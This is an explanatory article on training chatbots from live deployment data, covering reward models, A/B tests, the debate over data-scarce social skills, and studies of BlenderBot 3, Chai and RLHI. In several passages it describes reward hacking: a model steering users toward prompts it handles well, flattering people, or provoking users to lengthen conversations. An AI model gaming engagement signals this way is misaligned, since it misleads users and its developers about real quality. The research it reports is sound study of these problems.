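# Learning Social Skills from Mass Deployment: Live Conversations and A/B Tests as Training Data for AI

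## What deployed assistants record, and how a model learns from it

Learning from deployment means training an AI system on records of its own use. A deployed assistant is a chatbot open to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Meta AI. The company that runs it can keep records of what people typed, how they reacted to each answer and whether they came back. These records are its live interaction data. Many of the conversations are about dealing with other people, such as a quarrel with a sister or an awkward email to a manager. An AI system might therefore learn social skills from them, much as a salesperson or a mediator improves with practice.

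Models can learn mathematics and programming by trying thousands of problems, having a program check each answer, and learning from the result. Social skill is hard to train this way because no program can check whether an apology was well judged. Developers can instead use simulation, in which the assistant practises with modelled people or institutions. Typically, a second language model plays someone such as an angry sister, and the assistant tries to calm her down. Simulation costs little and hurts nobody, but the sister's reactions are only as lifelike as the model that produces them. Real users provide real reactions, but the company cannot replay their conversations and has to take whatever situations they bring.

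### How much people type

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same figure for ChatGPT on stage that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

The figures on what those people send are a year older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025. These totals are exact for the three consumer plans, but the shares by topic are estimates. A language model sorted one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations into 24 categories, with up to ten earlier messages as context. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made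 up 1.9%.

Multiplying the June 2025 volume by that share gives the number of plainly social messages:

2,627 million × 0.019 ≈ 50 million a day

This estimate multiplies the volume from one week in June 2025 by a share averaged over the thirteen months up to then, so it is right only if that week's share was near the average. If the share and the number of messages per user have not changed since, the rise from 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to 1.2 billion would bring the figure to about 85 million.

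Fifty million probably undercounts the messages about dealing with other people. The classifier labels the kind of help a user wants, so under its instructions an apology email to one's boss counts as personal writing, and a request to play an AI girlfriend counts as role play. It also put fewer messages than human labellers did into self-expression, the broader category that includes relationships. The sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations and everyone who opted out of sharing messages for training. Neither the sample nor the message volume includes business, enterprise or education plans.

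Marc Zao-Sanders gave a much higher estimate in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, ranking therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference to his sources, which were Reddit and Quora posts and online articles and may not reflect ordinary use.

### What the company can see

When a user asks ChatGPT for help with a message to her sister after a quarrel, the log records her request and the draft, and may include a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If she regenerated the answer, the log records that and keeps both drafts. It also shows whether she went on to ask for something softer, changed the subject or left, and whether she opened the app again the next day. Any of these reactions becomes a feedback signal once someone treats it as a sign of the draft's quality.

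None of these signals records what the sister did. Each is a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the outcome that matters, and most can be interpreted in two ways. For example, the user may have left because the draft was perfect or because it was hopeless.

Explicit ratings are the least ambiguous signal, but few people give them. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one conversation in 10,000 over a year and found roughly 60,000 cases in which a user rated a reply and then wrote another message. Taken at face value, that scales up to about 600 million such ratings among several hundred billion messages, or something like one per thousand messages. Of all ratings, 86% were positive. This is still an enormous data set, but it comes only from people who choose to rate replies, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that it may not represent everyone else.

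Far more replies get a follow-up message from the user than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the same researchers tried to infer satisfaction from those messages. Their classifier marked each exchange good, bad or unknown. It agreed with human labellers hardly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with each other was only 0.20. When the task was to say whether a message concerned work, the classifier reached 0.83. The satisfaction labels did bear some relation to the thumbs ratings. After a thumbs-up, a good label was 9.5 times as likely as a bad one. After a thumbs-down, the two were about equally likely, so a developer who relied on follow-up messages alone would miss much of the discontent.

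By the same labels, self-expression had more than seven good exchanges for every bad one, the highest ratio of any topic, while technical help had only 2.7. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT is better at comfort than at code. Broken code throws an error within seconds, and the user complains in the same conversation. Bad advice about a sister fails later, after the conversation is over, so the failure may not be reflected in the labels.

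A model may learn more from what users write than from whether they sound pleased. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two public collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS, to test whether training on the content of a complaint, such as a request for clarification, improved a model more than training on whether the feedback was positive or negative. It did on MTBench, which consists of short questions written for the test, but not on the longer and more complex questions of WildBench.

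These results fit a rule of thumb from the early days of ChatGPT. *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a 2022 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, ranked the judgements of paid raters above signals from ordinary use, and observed that higher-quality data is scarcer.

### Watching users and experimenting on them

Even if the logs show that users who received warm, chatty replies came back more often, the warmth may not have been the reason. People who write long, emotional messages tend to get warm replies, and they may also be more likely to return whatever reply they get. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

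*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) examines the same problem for medical chatbots, using statins as an example. Analysts can estimate the drug's effect from health records only if they adjust for everything that influences both the decision to take it and the patient's heart health. If they overlook a factor such as socioeconomic status, their estimate will be wrong, and they won't be able to detect the error from the data.

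An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning users to different versions of a system and comparing what they do. Because chance decides who gets the warm version, loneliness, age, mood and other unrecorded differences should balance out between the groups, apart from random variation that shrinks as the groups grow. If return visits differ by more than that variation, the only remaining explanation is the version. Companies report the result as a lift, the relative change in a metric between the test group and the control group. If 50.0% of the control group and 50.5% of the test group come back the next day, the lift is 1%. Only a service with a very large number of users can distinguish a lift that small from random variation.

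Random assignment shows what caused a metric to change, but not whether the metric was worth raising. Chatbot users also adjust what they ask based on the replies they have received. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats this as a route to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. A model can score better by inducing users to send prompts it already handles well. For example, if an assistant is good at pep talks but poor at family conflicts, and users stop asking it about family conflicts, its average rating rises even though none of its replies have improved.

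The same habit can hide real progress. If a new version handles family conflicts well but its users stopped raising them months ago, a short test will show no gain, because hardly anyone will have had time to discover the change. A version can also look good for a week just because it is new.

### From a logged conversation to new weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in post-training, it learns to give good responses. Companies can use live conversations in post-training. They do not always publish how their own systems work, but the general method is well known, and the message to the sister can illustrate it.

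The company first drops the conversations it isn't allowed to use, such as those of people who have opted out, and removes names and other identifying details. It also has to filter out spam and sabotage. When Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to improve from its users' feedback, it published a separate paper on keeping trolls from corrupting the data, according to Interconnects.

Next, people or software must turn the surviving records into labels. If the user regenerated the first draft and kept the second, the second can count as the better of the pair. Paid raters may also compare the two drafts, or a classifier may score her next message. Most replies draw no reaction, but some of those are good, and counting them all as failures can make a model trained on the labels less accurate. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports an R² of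 0.787 for its full method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of rated responses. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a model's predictions account for. It fell to 0.685 without the method's allowance for good replies that nobody had marked. The method also corrects for some replies being more likely than others to provoke any reaction. Removing that correction lowered R² by 12.8% on the same data and by 29.8% on HelpSteer, another such set.

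The labels then train a reward model, a model that predicts how a response will be judged. It takes a conversation and a reply and returns a single number, r. For pairs of replies, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model then stands in for the users, so the process already contains a limited simulation of a person, which gives scores but doesn't reply.

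In reinforcement learning (RL), which is training that makes outputs with higher reward more likely, the assistant writes several new drafts to the sister. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that drafts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The cycle repeats over a great many prompts. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Weisenthal writes the general form as

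expected utility − λ × (distance from the imitated policy)

where a policy is the rule that gives each possible reply its probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a small λ the model can follow the reward a long way from normal human prose, and with a large one it barely moves.

Fine-tuning on examples is simpler because it needs no reward model. The developer picks logged drafts that users liked and trains the model to reproduce them. Weisenthal objects that plain imitation copies habits and ignores results. For example, a system that imitated doctors who prescribe statins based on cholesterol alone would never take heart attacks into account. Choosing only drafts that users liked partly accounts for results, but only to the extent that users' preferences reflect them.

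The drafts that the assistant writes during RL are on-policy data, meaning they come from the version of the model now in training. The logged user reactions are off-policy, because they are responses to drafts by an older version. The standard correction weights each logged outcome by π/π₀, where π₀ is the probability that the old version gave that reply and π is the probability that the new version gives it. For example, if the old version opened with a certain apology in 10% of cases and the new one does so in 40%, each logged outcome of that apology counts four times.

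The correction needs a log that contains every confounder. A chatbot's operator can meet this requirement more easily than a hospital can, because the chatbot's reply depends only on chance and the text that went into the model, and the operator can log that text. But over a reply of several hundred words, the ratios become so uneven that a few cases can dominate the average. The log also has no reactions to reweight for replies the old version would never have given. For both reasons, the operator still has to try the new version with users.

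The A/B test at the end of the process does this. After internal checks, the company gives the new version to a random share of users and compares its metrics with those of the current version. If it is satisfied with the results, the company releases the new version to everyone, and their conversations become data for the next round.

Between releases, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Chatterji and colleagues mention only "occasional updates" to ChatGPT's weights and to its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every query. An assistant can seem to learn within a conversation because its input includes the earlier messages, and some products also add notes from a user's previous chats, but neither changes the weights. If the user returns on Monday to report that the message made things worse with her sister, a stranger who asks for similar help on Tuesday gets an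 answer from the same model as before. Her report can affect the answers he gets only through a later round of training. Some recommendation systems update much more often. Interconnects described one of them, the Monolith system of TikTok's owner ByteDance, in 2022 as an exception to the general practice of training in batches. Monolith keeps training while in service and regularly copies the new parameters to the live product.

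## The argument that social domains are not short of data

Researchers disagree about whether records like these could make a model good at dealing with people. Doubters argue that humans learn these skills mostly by practice. A manager who reorganises a department may wait two years to find out whether it worked, and few managers do it more than four or five times. A simulated department would give faster but less reliable results. A person can learn a good deal from five attempts, but current AI models usually need far more. The doubters conclude that social and institutional skill is a data-scarce domain, one where a learner gets too few informative trials to become good by practice, and that AI will stay weak at it.

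The reply is that a chatbot with a billion users has more interactions with people in a day than any manager has in a lifetime.

### The case for scarcity

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the doubters' case most fully. He argues against the idea that an AI company could automate its own research and soon afterwards have a system that surpasses people at everything, without leaving the data centre. He thinks models become good at what they get to practise and that AI companies lack the data for them to practise most things, though he admits the point about data is partly a guess.

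He argues that for most kinds of work, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work. Players of the board game Dominion have published plenty of strategy advice, and Anthropic's Claude writes convincingly about the game but isn't very good at playing it. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself.

A better learning algorithm would not close this gap. Reed argues that improving a model's sample efficiency, the amount it learns from each example, does not help when there are no examples.

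He also gives two reasons for doubting simulation. The first is that without real results, researchers cannot tell whether a model is improving. For example, on SWE-Bench, a programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The second, which he calls more speculative, is that some of the data does not exist until somebody acts. Nobody knows what customers will pay until they face a real offer, and a simulator has no special access to their answer.

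Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also argues that models learn inefficiently. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why real-world trials are slow by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Both improve through a feedback loop. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the car again. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving from one round to the next.

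Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays even where nobody's life is at risk. A travel-booking agent can't simply learn by trial and error when its errors leave customers without flights. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each sector or even each firm, and firms may refuse to share their data. To advance social science, an AI would probably need to experiment on people or institutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should allow such experiments to multiply quickly. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that an AI cannot overcome these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system.

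### What the reply has to establish

The reply to all this needs four premises:

1. Deployed systems take part in very many social exchanges.
2. These exchanges carry signals of whether the system did well.
3. Models can learn from the signals.
4. What they learn transfers to the skills at issue, such as negotiating or running an organisation.

The argument fails if any of its parts is false. These parts come from different writers, some of whom doubt the argument as a whole.

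The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued in 2021, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, that persuading people and keeping them engaged suit machine learning well. Both have a short horizon, meaning that little time passes between an action and the outcome by which it should be judged. A system that tries to change someone's mind can get rough feedback within minutes from the attitude the person expresses. Developers can collect this feedback in large volumes and can start by having the system imitate skilled human persuaders. Even if they scored the system on the person's opinion several days later, Barnes thought, training it would be much easier than training a system that had to act in the world over days to years.

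Barnes meant this as a warning. A labeller can immediately tell whether an argument persuaded him, but it may take an expert to check whether it was correct. She therefore expected companies training on simple customer feedback to tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that copies of a model could "amalgamate their learnings", whereas each human employee learns one job at a time. One system would then in effect be learning every job in the economy. This depends on continual learning, which means updating a model from experience while it is in use, without losing what it already knew. Patel called the lack of this ability a huge problem and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a human does in any white-collar work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has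 been more hopeful, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

By August 2026, Patel had predicted in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that once models could learn this way, the company with the best model would increase its lead, because it would attract more users with harder work and their feedback would improve the model further. He concedes that merging what many copies have learned into one model may be harder than updating each copy separately, but he expects engineers to solve that too.

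Reed agrees with Patel that the data must come from deployment, and credits him with an earlier version of the idea, but denies that it will come cheaply or soon. He expects AI companies to work through the economy one field at a time, either finding customers and persuading them to share data or building and running their own businesses. In a footnote he exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Because marketing and communications are partly social skills, this exemption narrows the disagreement to whether ordinary use of a chatbot counts as the practice that Reed says models need.

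### How many different situations

The claim about volume is the easiest to accept. By the earlier estimate, ChatGPT alone received about 50 million plainly social messages a day in mid-2025. But many of them must resemble one another, and a model learns little more from ten thousand messages about declining a wedding invitation than from the first hundred.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects returns to diminish for this reason. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. He suspects that the gains would follow a power law. To take an invented exponent, suppose that a model's error rate falls in proportion to

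N^(−0.1)

where N is the number of copies at work. Going from a thousand copies to a million would then halve the errors, and halving them again would take a billion. How soon the gains become negligible depends on how many unusual cases a job contains and how much they matter.

To test the claim properly, someone with access to the logs would have to count situations instead of messages. They could sort the exchanges into kinds, such as custody disputes, pay negotiations and boards about to split, and see how many kinds occur often enough to learn from. The 24 categories in the OpenAI working paper are too broad for this, since they do not separate a breakup from a quarrel over a will. With finer categories, they would probably find many breakups and very few coalition talks.

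### A million quarrels without endings

Suppose an assistant has advised on a million family quarrels, and its operator has never learned how any of them ended. The operator randomly gave half the users a draft that apologised at once and the other half a draft that first proposed a few days' silence. In the first group, 80% liked the draft, compared with 70% in the second. With 500,000 people in each group, the margin of error on each figure is about a tenth of a percentage point, so the operator can be practically certain which draft users prefer.

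Now suppose that 60% of the quarrels ended in reconciliation when the user apologized immediately and 70% when she waited. An operator who trained on the ratings would teach the model to give the worse advice. Data from another hundred million quarrels would not correct this, because more data reduces random error but not the difference between what pleased the user and what worked with her sister.

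A small sample with known endings would do much better. If the operator picked 500 users at random from each group and learned how their quarrels ended, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.03

or three percentage points. A true difference of ten points would pass the usual 5% test of significance about nine times in ten. On the question of which advice works, a thousand quarrels with endings are therefore worth more than a million without.

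The numbers are invented, and real ratings may be a better guide than these. A user knows her own sister, and if she dislikes a draft, she may be right that her sister would take it badly. Her reactions are useful for training if they are more favourable, on average, to replies that work better, even if they don't predict each outcome. A large volume of data can then help a great deal, because it lets a developer detect a faint signal in a lot of noise.

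Some users also return to say how things turned out, or paste in the other person's reply. If one in 10,000 social messages contained such a report, 50 million social messages a day would yield 5,000 reports. These reports may offer the best support for the claim that the exchanges contain signals of success. But the users who return are not a random sample, and each describes events only from their own side.

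A company could find out how far to trust its signals by asking a random sample of users a few weeks later how things ended, then comparing their answers with their original reactions. If users had preferred the drafts that later worked, the company could rely on their reactions when it didn't know the outcome. If there was no relation, the logs would be evidence of little beyond users' taste. The satisfaction classifier in the OpenAI working paper is not an encouraging precedent, since it did poorly even at detecting whether the user was pleased, which should be easier than detecting whether the advice worked.

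### Learning from weak signals

Even with good signals, a model might learn too inefficiently to make use of them. The main reason to think this problem can be overcome comes from Ryan Greenblatt's comment on Patel's June essay. His best guess is that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree. A company can compensate with more data than any human sees, because it can train a model once and then run it everywhere.

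He adds the condition that the judgement of success has to hold up when the model is optimising against it. Extra data can compensate for slow learning, but not for reward hacking.

Patel is less optimistic about the method. His video editors became very good by noticing many small things about his audience, and nobody had to build a training course for each part of their work. He compares today's models to a queue of beginners on the saxophone, each of whom plays once and leaves written notes for the next. No beginner can play well just from reading notes, however good they are. The comparison is a good objection to products that store notes from earlier chats. It is a weaker objection to updating a model's weights using millions of conversations, although that is still far from the deliberate practice he has in mind.

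If conversations taught models a great deal, the company with the most users would probably pull ahead. Patel observed in December 2025 that user engagement had done very little to reduce competition among AI companies. This is weak, indirect evidence against the reply. As he says, companies may be catching up by hiring each other's staff, picking up rumours or reverse-engineering each other's products. He was also comparing models in general, which might not reveal a lead in social skill.

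A more direct test would train only one of two copies of a model on live signals. The company would then randomly assign users to the copies and compare the results on a measure not used in training. The experiment by Liu, Zhang and Choi comes fairly close, although it used written test questions instead of users. It found a gain, but not on long, complex questions, which most serious quarrels probably resemble.

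### From one listener to an institution

If a model does learn from its conversations, Reed's distinction between doing a task and writing about it suggests which skills it would acquire. When the assistant tries to calm the user down or change her mind, the chat is the task, just as code is for a programmer, and the log contains both the attempt and her response. But the log contains only her own description of the quarrel with her sister. Reed compares learning from descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

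Barnes's argument therefore works much better for persuasion than for coalition-building. An organiser who wants five groups to back a housing bill has to win over people who watch one another, remember old grievances and may pull out after agreeing. A chat with one person contains none of this behaviour, even if that person is the organiser asking for advice every day.

Running an institution is further away still. A director's decisions interact, their effects can take years to appear, and there is no second copy of the institution to show what would have happened otherwise. Barnes made a similar distinction. She associated the ability to plan over months across different kinds of activity, enough to do 90% of a chief executive's job, with a more powerful sort of AI. She thought persuasive systems might arrive several years sooner because short-horizon planning is enough for them.

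A reader's comment on Patel's December essay is more optimistic overall but makes a comparable exception. The commenter grants that AI might need a thousand times as much data as a person to become good at something, but expects tens of thousands of copies to gather that data so quickly that together they would learn most jobs faster than people do. The commenter excludes winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

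Chairing a central bank through a banking crisis looks like another exception, but there are many small firms and tenants' associations, and an AI that helped to run thousands of them could in principle learn from all of them at once. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could prevent this, since each organisation has its own unwritten knowledge and may not want to share it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical even about persuasion. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because they think human performance is already near the limit. They consider existing tests weak evidence on this, because the subjects had little to lose. In some of one study's tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity. Training data has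 the same problem. Developers can easily collect millions of examples of changed opinions, partly because people give up so little by changing their minds, so a model could become very good at changing opinions without learning how to get anyone to make a sacrifice.

To find out whether the learning transfers, researchers could train a model on live conversations and test it on work that those conversations don't contain. For example, they could have it mediate between several parties over a few weeks, with real money at stake, and compare it with human mediators and with the same model before the training. If the model had improved in private chats but not in mediation, the argument that social domains are not short of data would hold for persuasion but not for harder social skills.

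## Chatbots trained on users' replies and behaviour

Few users rate a chatbot's replies, but nearly all of them answer, ask again or leave after reading one. Since 2022, researchers at Meta and the app company Chai Research have turned this behaviour into labels and used them to improve chatbots. The first of these chatbots, Meta's BlenderBot 3, still had rating buttons, but Meta's experience with it showed that ratings alone could do little.

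### BlenderBot 3 and its hostile users

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. The paper that introduced the system, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), calls the training plan continual learning, but says training would happen in large successive batches and the model would not change while in use.

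The successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from these conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report more than 353,000 conversations with 6.2 million messages. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Of the 227,637 conversations they analysed, 60,128 (about 26%) were adversarial, though they put the share of adversarial participants at 30%. Some of these participants were testing the bot and others routinely sent it abuse. Paid crowdworkers rated 45.5% of these participants' messages as good, compared with 77.2% of the bot's replies to them. The proportion of hostile users seems to depend on publicity, because Meta saw far fewer of them in a small trial before the press covered the launch.

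Users gave a thumbs up to about 2% of the bot's messages and a thumbs down to another 2%. Crowdworkers often disagreed with these ratings, and saw nothing wrong with 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. A reward model trained on the users' ratings matched the crowdworkers' labels on 80.7% of test messages. One trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, with only a quarter as many labels. The test favours the second model because it treats the crowdworkers' labels as correct. Still, adding the users' ratings to the crowdworkers' labels raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

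Xu and colleagues tried several ways of using the data on a small version of the bot. They scored each by the share of the bot's replies that their reward model rated as good, which was 83.3% before the new training. Imitating everything users had typed lowered the share to 79.0%, and imitating everything the bot had said raised it only to 84.2%. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised it to 85.1%. Training a reward model on those ratings and using it to label every message the bot had sent, including unrated ones, raised it to 89.5%. The best result, 94.5%, also required the crowdworkers' labels and a second round of training on replies from the improved bot. That result is partly circular, because the same reward model supplied the labels and the final score.

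The full-sized bot was instead evaluated by people. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%, in a sample that excluded unsafe conversations. Feedback from the public changed by fewer percentage points, with likes rising from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages and dislikes falling from 1.63% to 1.40%.

Training on the reward model's labels did not teach the bot to handle hostile people. In the most adversarial conversations, the small version gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% afterwards. The researchers raised the rate to more than 99% by adding examples in which the bot calls the topic sensitive and suggests talking about something else. That keeps the bot from being offensive, but a person who is good with angry people has more than one way to respond.

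Conversation logs can remain useful after a company replaces the model that produced them. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2023) found that feedback on small models also improved a model more than fifty times as large, though the feedback came from paid crowdworkers rather than the public.

### Labels from the next reply

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, labelled 3.1 million BlenderBot messages by what the user did next, without using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Under one label, a message was good if the user replied at all. Another required a reply of at least 20 words. A third required a reply of at least five words with a joyful tone, which a separate classifier detected.

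For each label, they trained a model to predict whether a message would receive it, given the conversation so far. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This improves the replies without changing the chatbot's weights.

Crowdworkers compared the results with the original bot's replies. The 20-word label did best: its win rate was 12 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The joy label led by 9.5 points, and the label for any reply at all did slightly worse than the original bot.

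Pang and colleagues also had a language model check the replies for bad behaviour. It classed 17% of the original bot's replies as controversial. Choosing replies likely to get any answer raised that share to 24.5%, while choosing for joy lowered it to 8.5%. Unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5% under both the any-reply and the 20-word labels. The researchers suspect that the bot was provoking people into answering. Crowdworkers still liked the replies chosen with the 20-word label best overall.

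Favouring replies that users answer joyfully also has a drawback. The researchers point out that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid talking about injustice or a bad day. A woman who has just quarrelled with her sister is unlikely to answer joyfully, however good the reply, so a bot that learns from joyful answers might learn to change the subject.

### Chai's test of conversation length

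Chai Research ran an app on which millions of people a day chatted with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on pseudo-labels, which are labels inferred from users' behaviour rather than assigned by annotators.

One pseudo-label marked a reply as good if the user went on to send at least K more messages. K was 1 at first, but 2 worked better. Another pseudo-label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, but 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted these ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

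At each turn the chatbot sampled four replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. This method is called best-of-N sampling, with N = 4 here. Increasing the number of candidates from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by another 13.6% but required four times as much computation.

The company first compared versions in short A/B tests of conversation length, measured in user messages per session. In these tests, each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data, up to 24 million examples, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length. This supports the argument that more data helps, but with diminishing returns.

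Irvine and colleagues then tested promising versions on groups of at least 10,000 new users, whom they followed for thirty days. They measured retention as the share of users who used the chatbot on the thirtieth day. The table shows the lift in retention from each of three reward models, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
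|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the first two rows are probably, but not certainly, in the right order. The company also advertises an increase of up to 70% in conversation length, but the version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%.

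The reward model that lengthened conversations most thus did least to bring users back. A bot can prolong a conversation by picking a fight, as BlenderBot may have done, or by asking unnecessary questions. A label based on length also counts a useful reply as a failure if it ends the conversation at once. Length also depends on things other than what the bot says. Conversations became 3% shorter when Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to each reply.

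Conversation length is easier to defend as a measure for Chai, which was selling entertainment, than for an assistant that gives advice. Retention is probably the better measure for both, since people had to choose to come back, but it is still a proxy because they may return out of habit or loneliness.

### From a complaint to a training pair

All these methods reduce a user's response to a single label, so they lose most of what a user conveys by explaining what is wrong with a reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a team from Meta and Johns Hopkins University tries to use the content of these explanations with a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI).

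One study used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in exchange for free access. When a language model sorted the users' messages, 26.5% repeated an earlier request with some correction or added detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, corrections made up 83% of what people wrote. By contrast, most ratings given through ChatGPT's rating buttons were positive. People who want a better answer apparently tend to ask for it instead of pressing thumbs-down.

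An invented example shows how a complaint becomes training data. A woman asks an AI assistant to write a text message to her sister after the two quarrel about a loan. The assistant's draft begins "I wish to express my sincere regret" and goes on for two paragraphs. She replies, "She'll think a lawyer wrote this. Make it shorter and leave out the loan."

1. A classifier marks her message as a new attempt with feedback.
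2. The model receives her request, the first draft and her complaint, and writes a second draft: "I'm sorry about Sunday. Can I call you tonight?"
3. A reward model scores both drafts. If the second scores lower than the first, the developer discards the case. A further filter removes examples of poor overall quality.
4. The developer stores her original request with the second draft as the preferred answer and the first as the rejected one.

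The stored request does not include her complaint, so the model has to learn to write the plainer message before anyone objects to the stiff one.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without needing a reward model at this stage. It uses the same formula for preferences as a reward model does, but calculates each draft's score, s, from the probabilities of the model in training:

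s = β × log(π / π₀)

π is the probability the model now assigns to the draft, π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the score responds to a difference between the two. P is the chance that the second draft is preferred. At the start the two models are identical, so both drafts score zero and P is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the second draft and halved that of the first. The second draft's score is then about 0.14 higher than the first's, and P is about 53.5%. Training adjusts the weights to raise P across all the pairs.

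Jin and colleagues also adapt the training to each user, because preferences differ. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. A language model summarises each person's past conversations in a short description, or persona, such as "likes brief, informal messages". The model being trained receives this persona along with the request.

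Many requests get no follow-up. For these, the model writes 64 candidate replies, and a reward model scores them based on the user's persona. If a user's history shows that she likes statistics, replies with statistics score higher. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair. The request and history come from a real person, but nobody reacted to any of the 64 replies.

### How much the complaints added

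The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. To avoid training it on ChatGPT's writing, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. The users' complaints were therefore about ChatGPT's original replies, and may not always have applied to the Llama replies that replaced them.

For the main test, they held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read each person's earlier conversations and judged whether that person would prefer the new reply or ChatGPT's original.

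| Training of the Llama model | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made using the complaint | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% |

Rewriting with the complaint raised the score by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 points for rewriting without it. The content of the complaints therefore accounts for 5.7 points, less than a third of the gain. Adding the persona to the reward-model method raised its score by 3.4 points. The gain was larger when o3 judged only how well a reply suited the person (61.0% with the persona, 52.7% without).

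The complaints and personas made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions that involves no particular user. Rewrites scored 35.2% with the complaint and 34.7% without it, after adjustment for length. The reward-model method scored 77.9% with personas and 77.0% without.

Ten human judges each compared replies at 50 points in the conversations. They preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. This confirms that the training helped, but the judges did not see the versions trained without complaints or personas, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the users.

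The method also needs a good filter. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on the main test with the quality checks, but only 2.5 without them. The users' corrections were of little use until an existing reward model had removed the bad ones. Data from 1,268 users also gave better results than the same amount from ten heavy users, which fits the suspicion that many messages from similar situations teach a model little.

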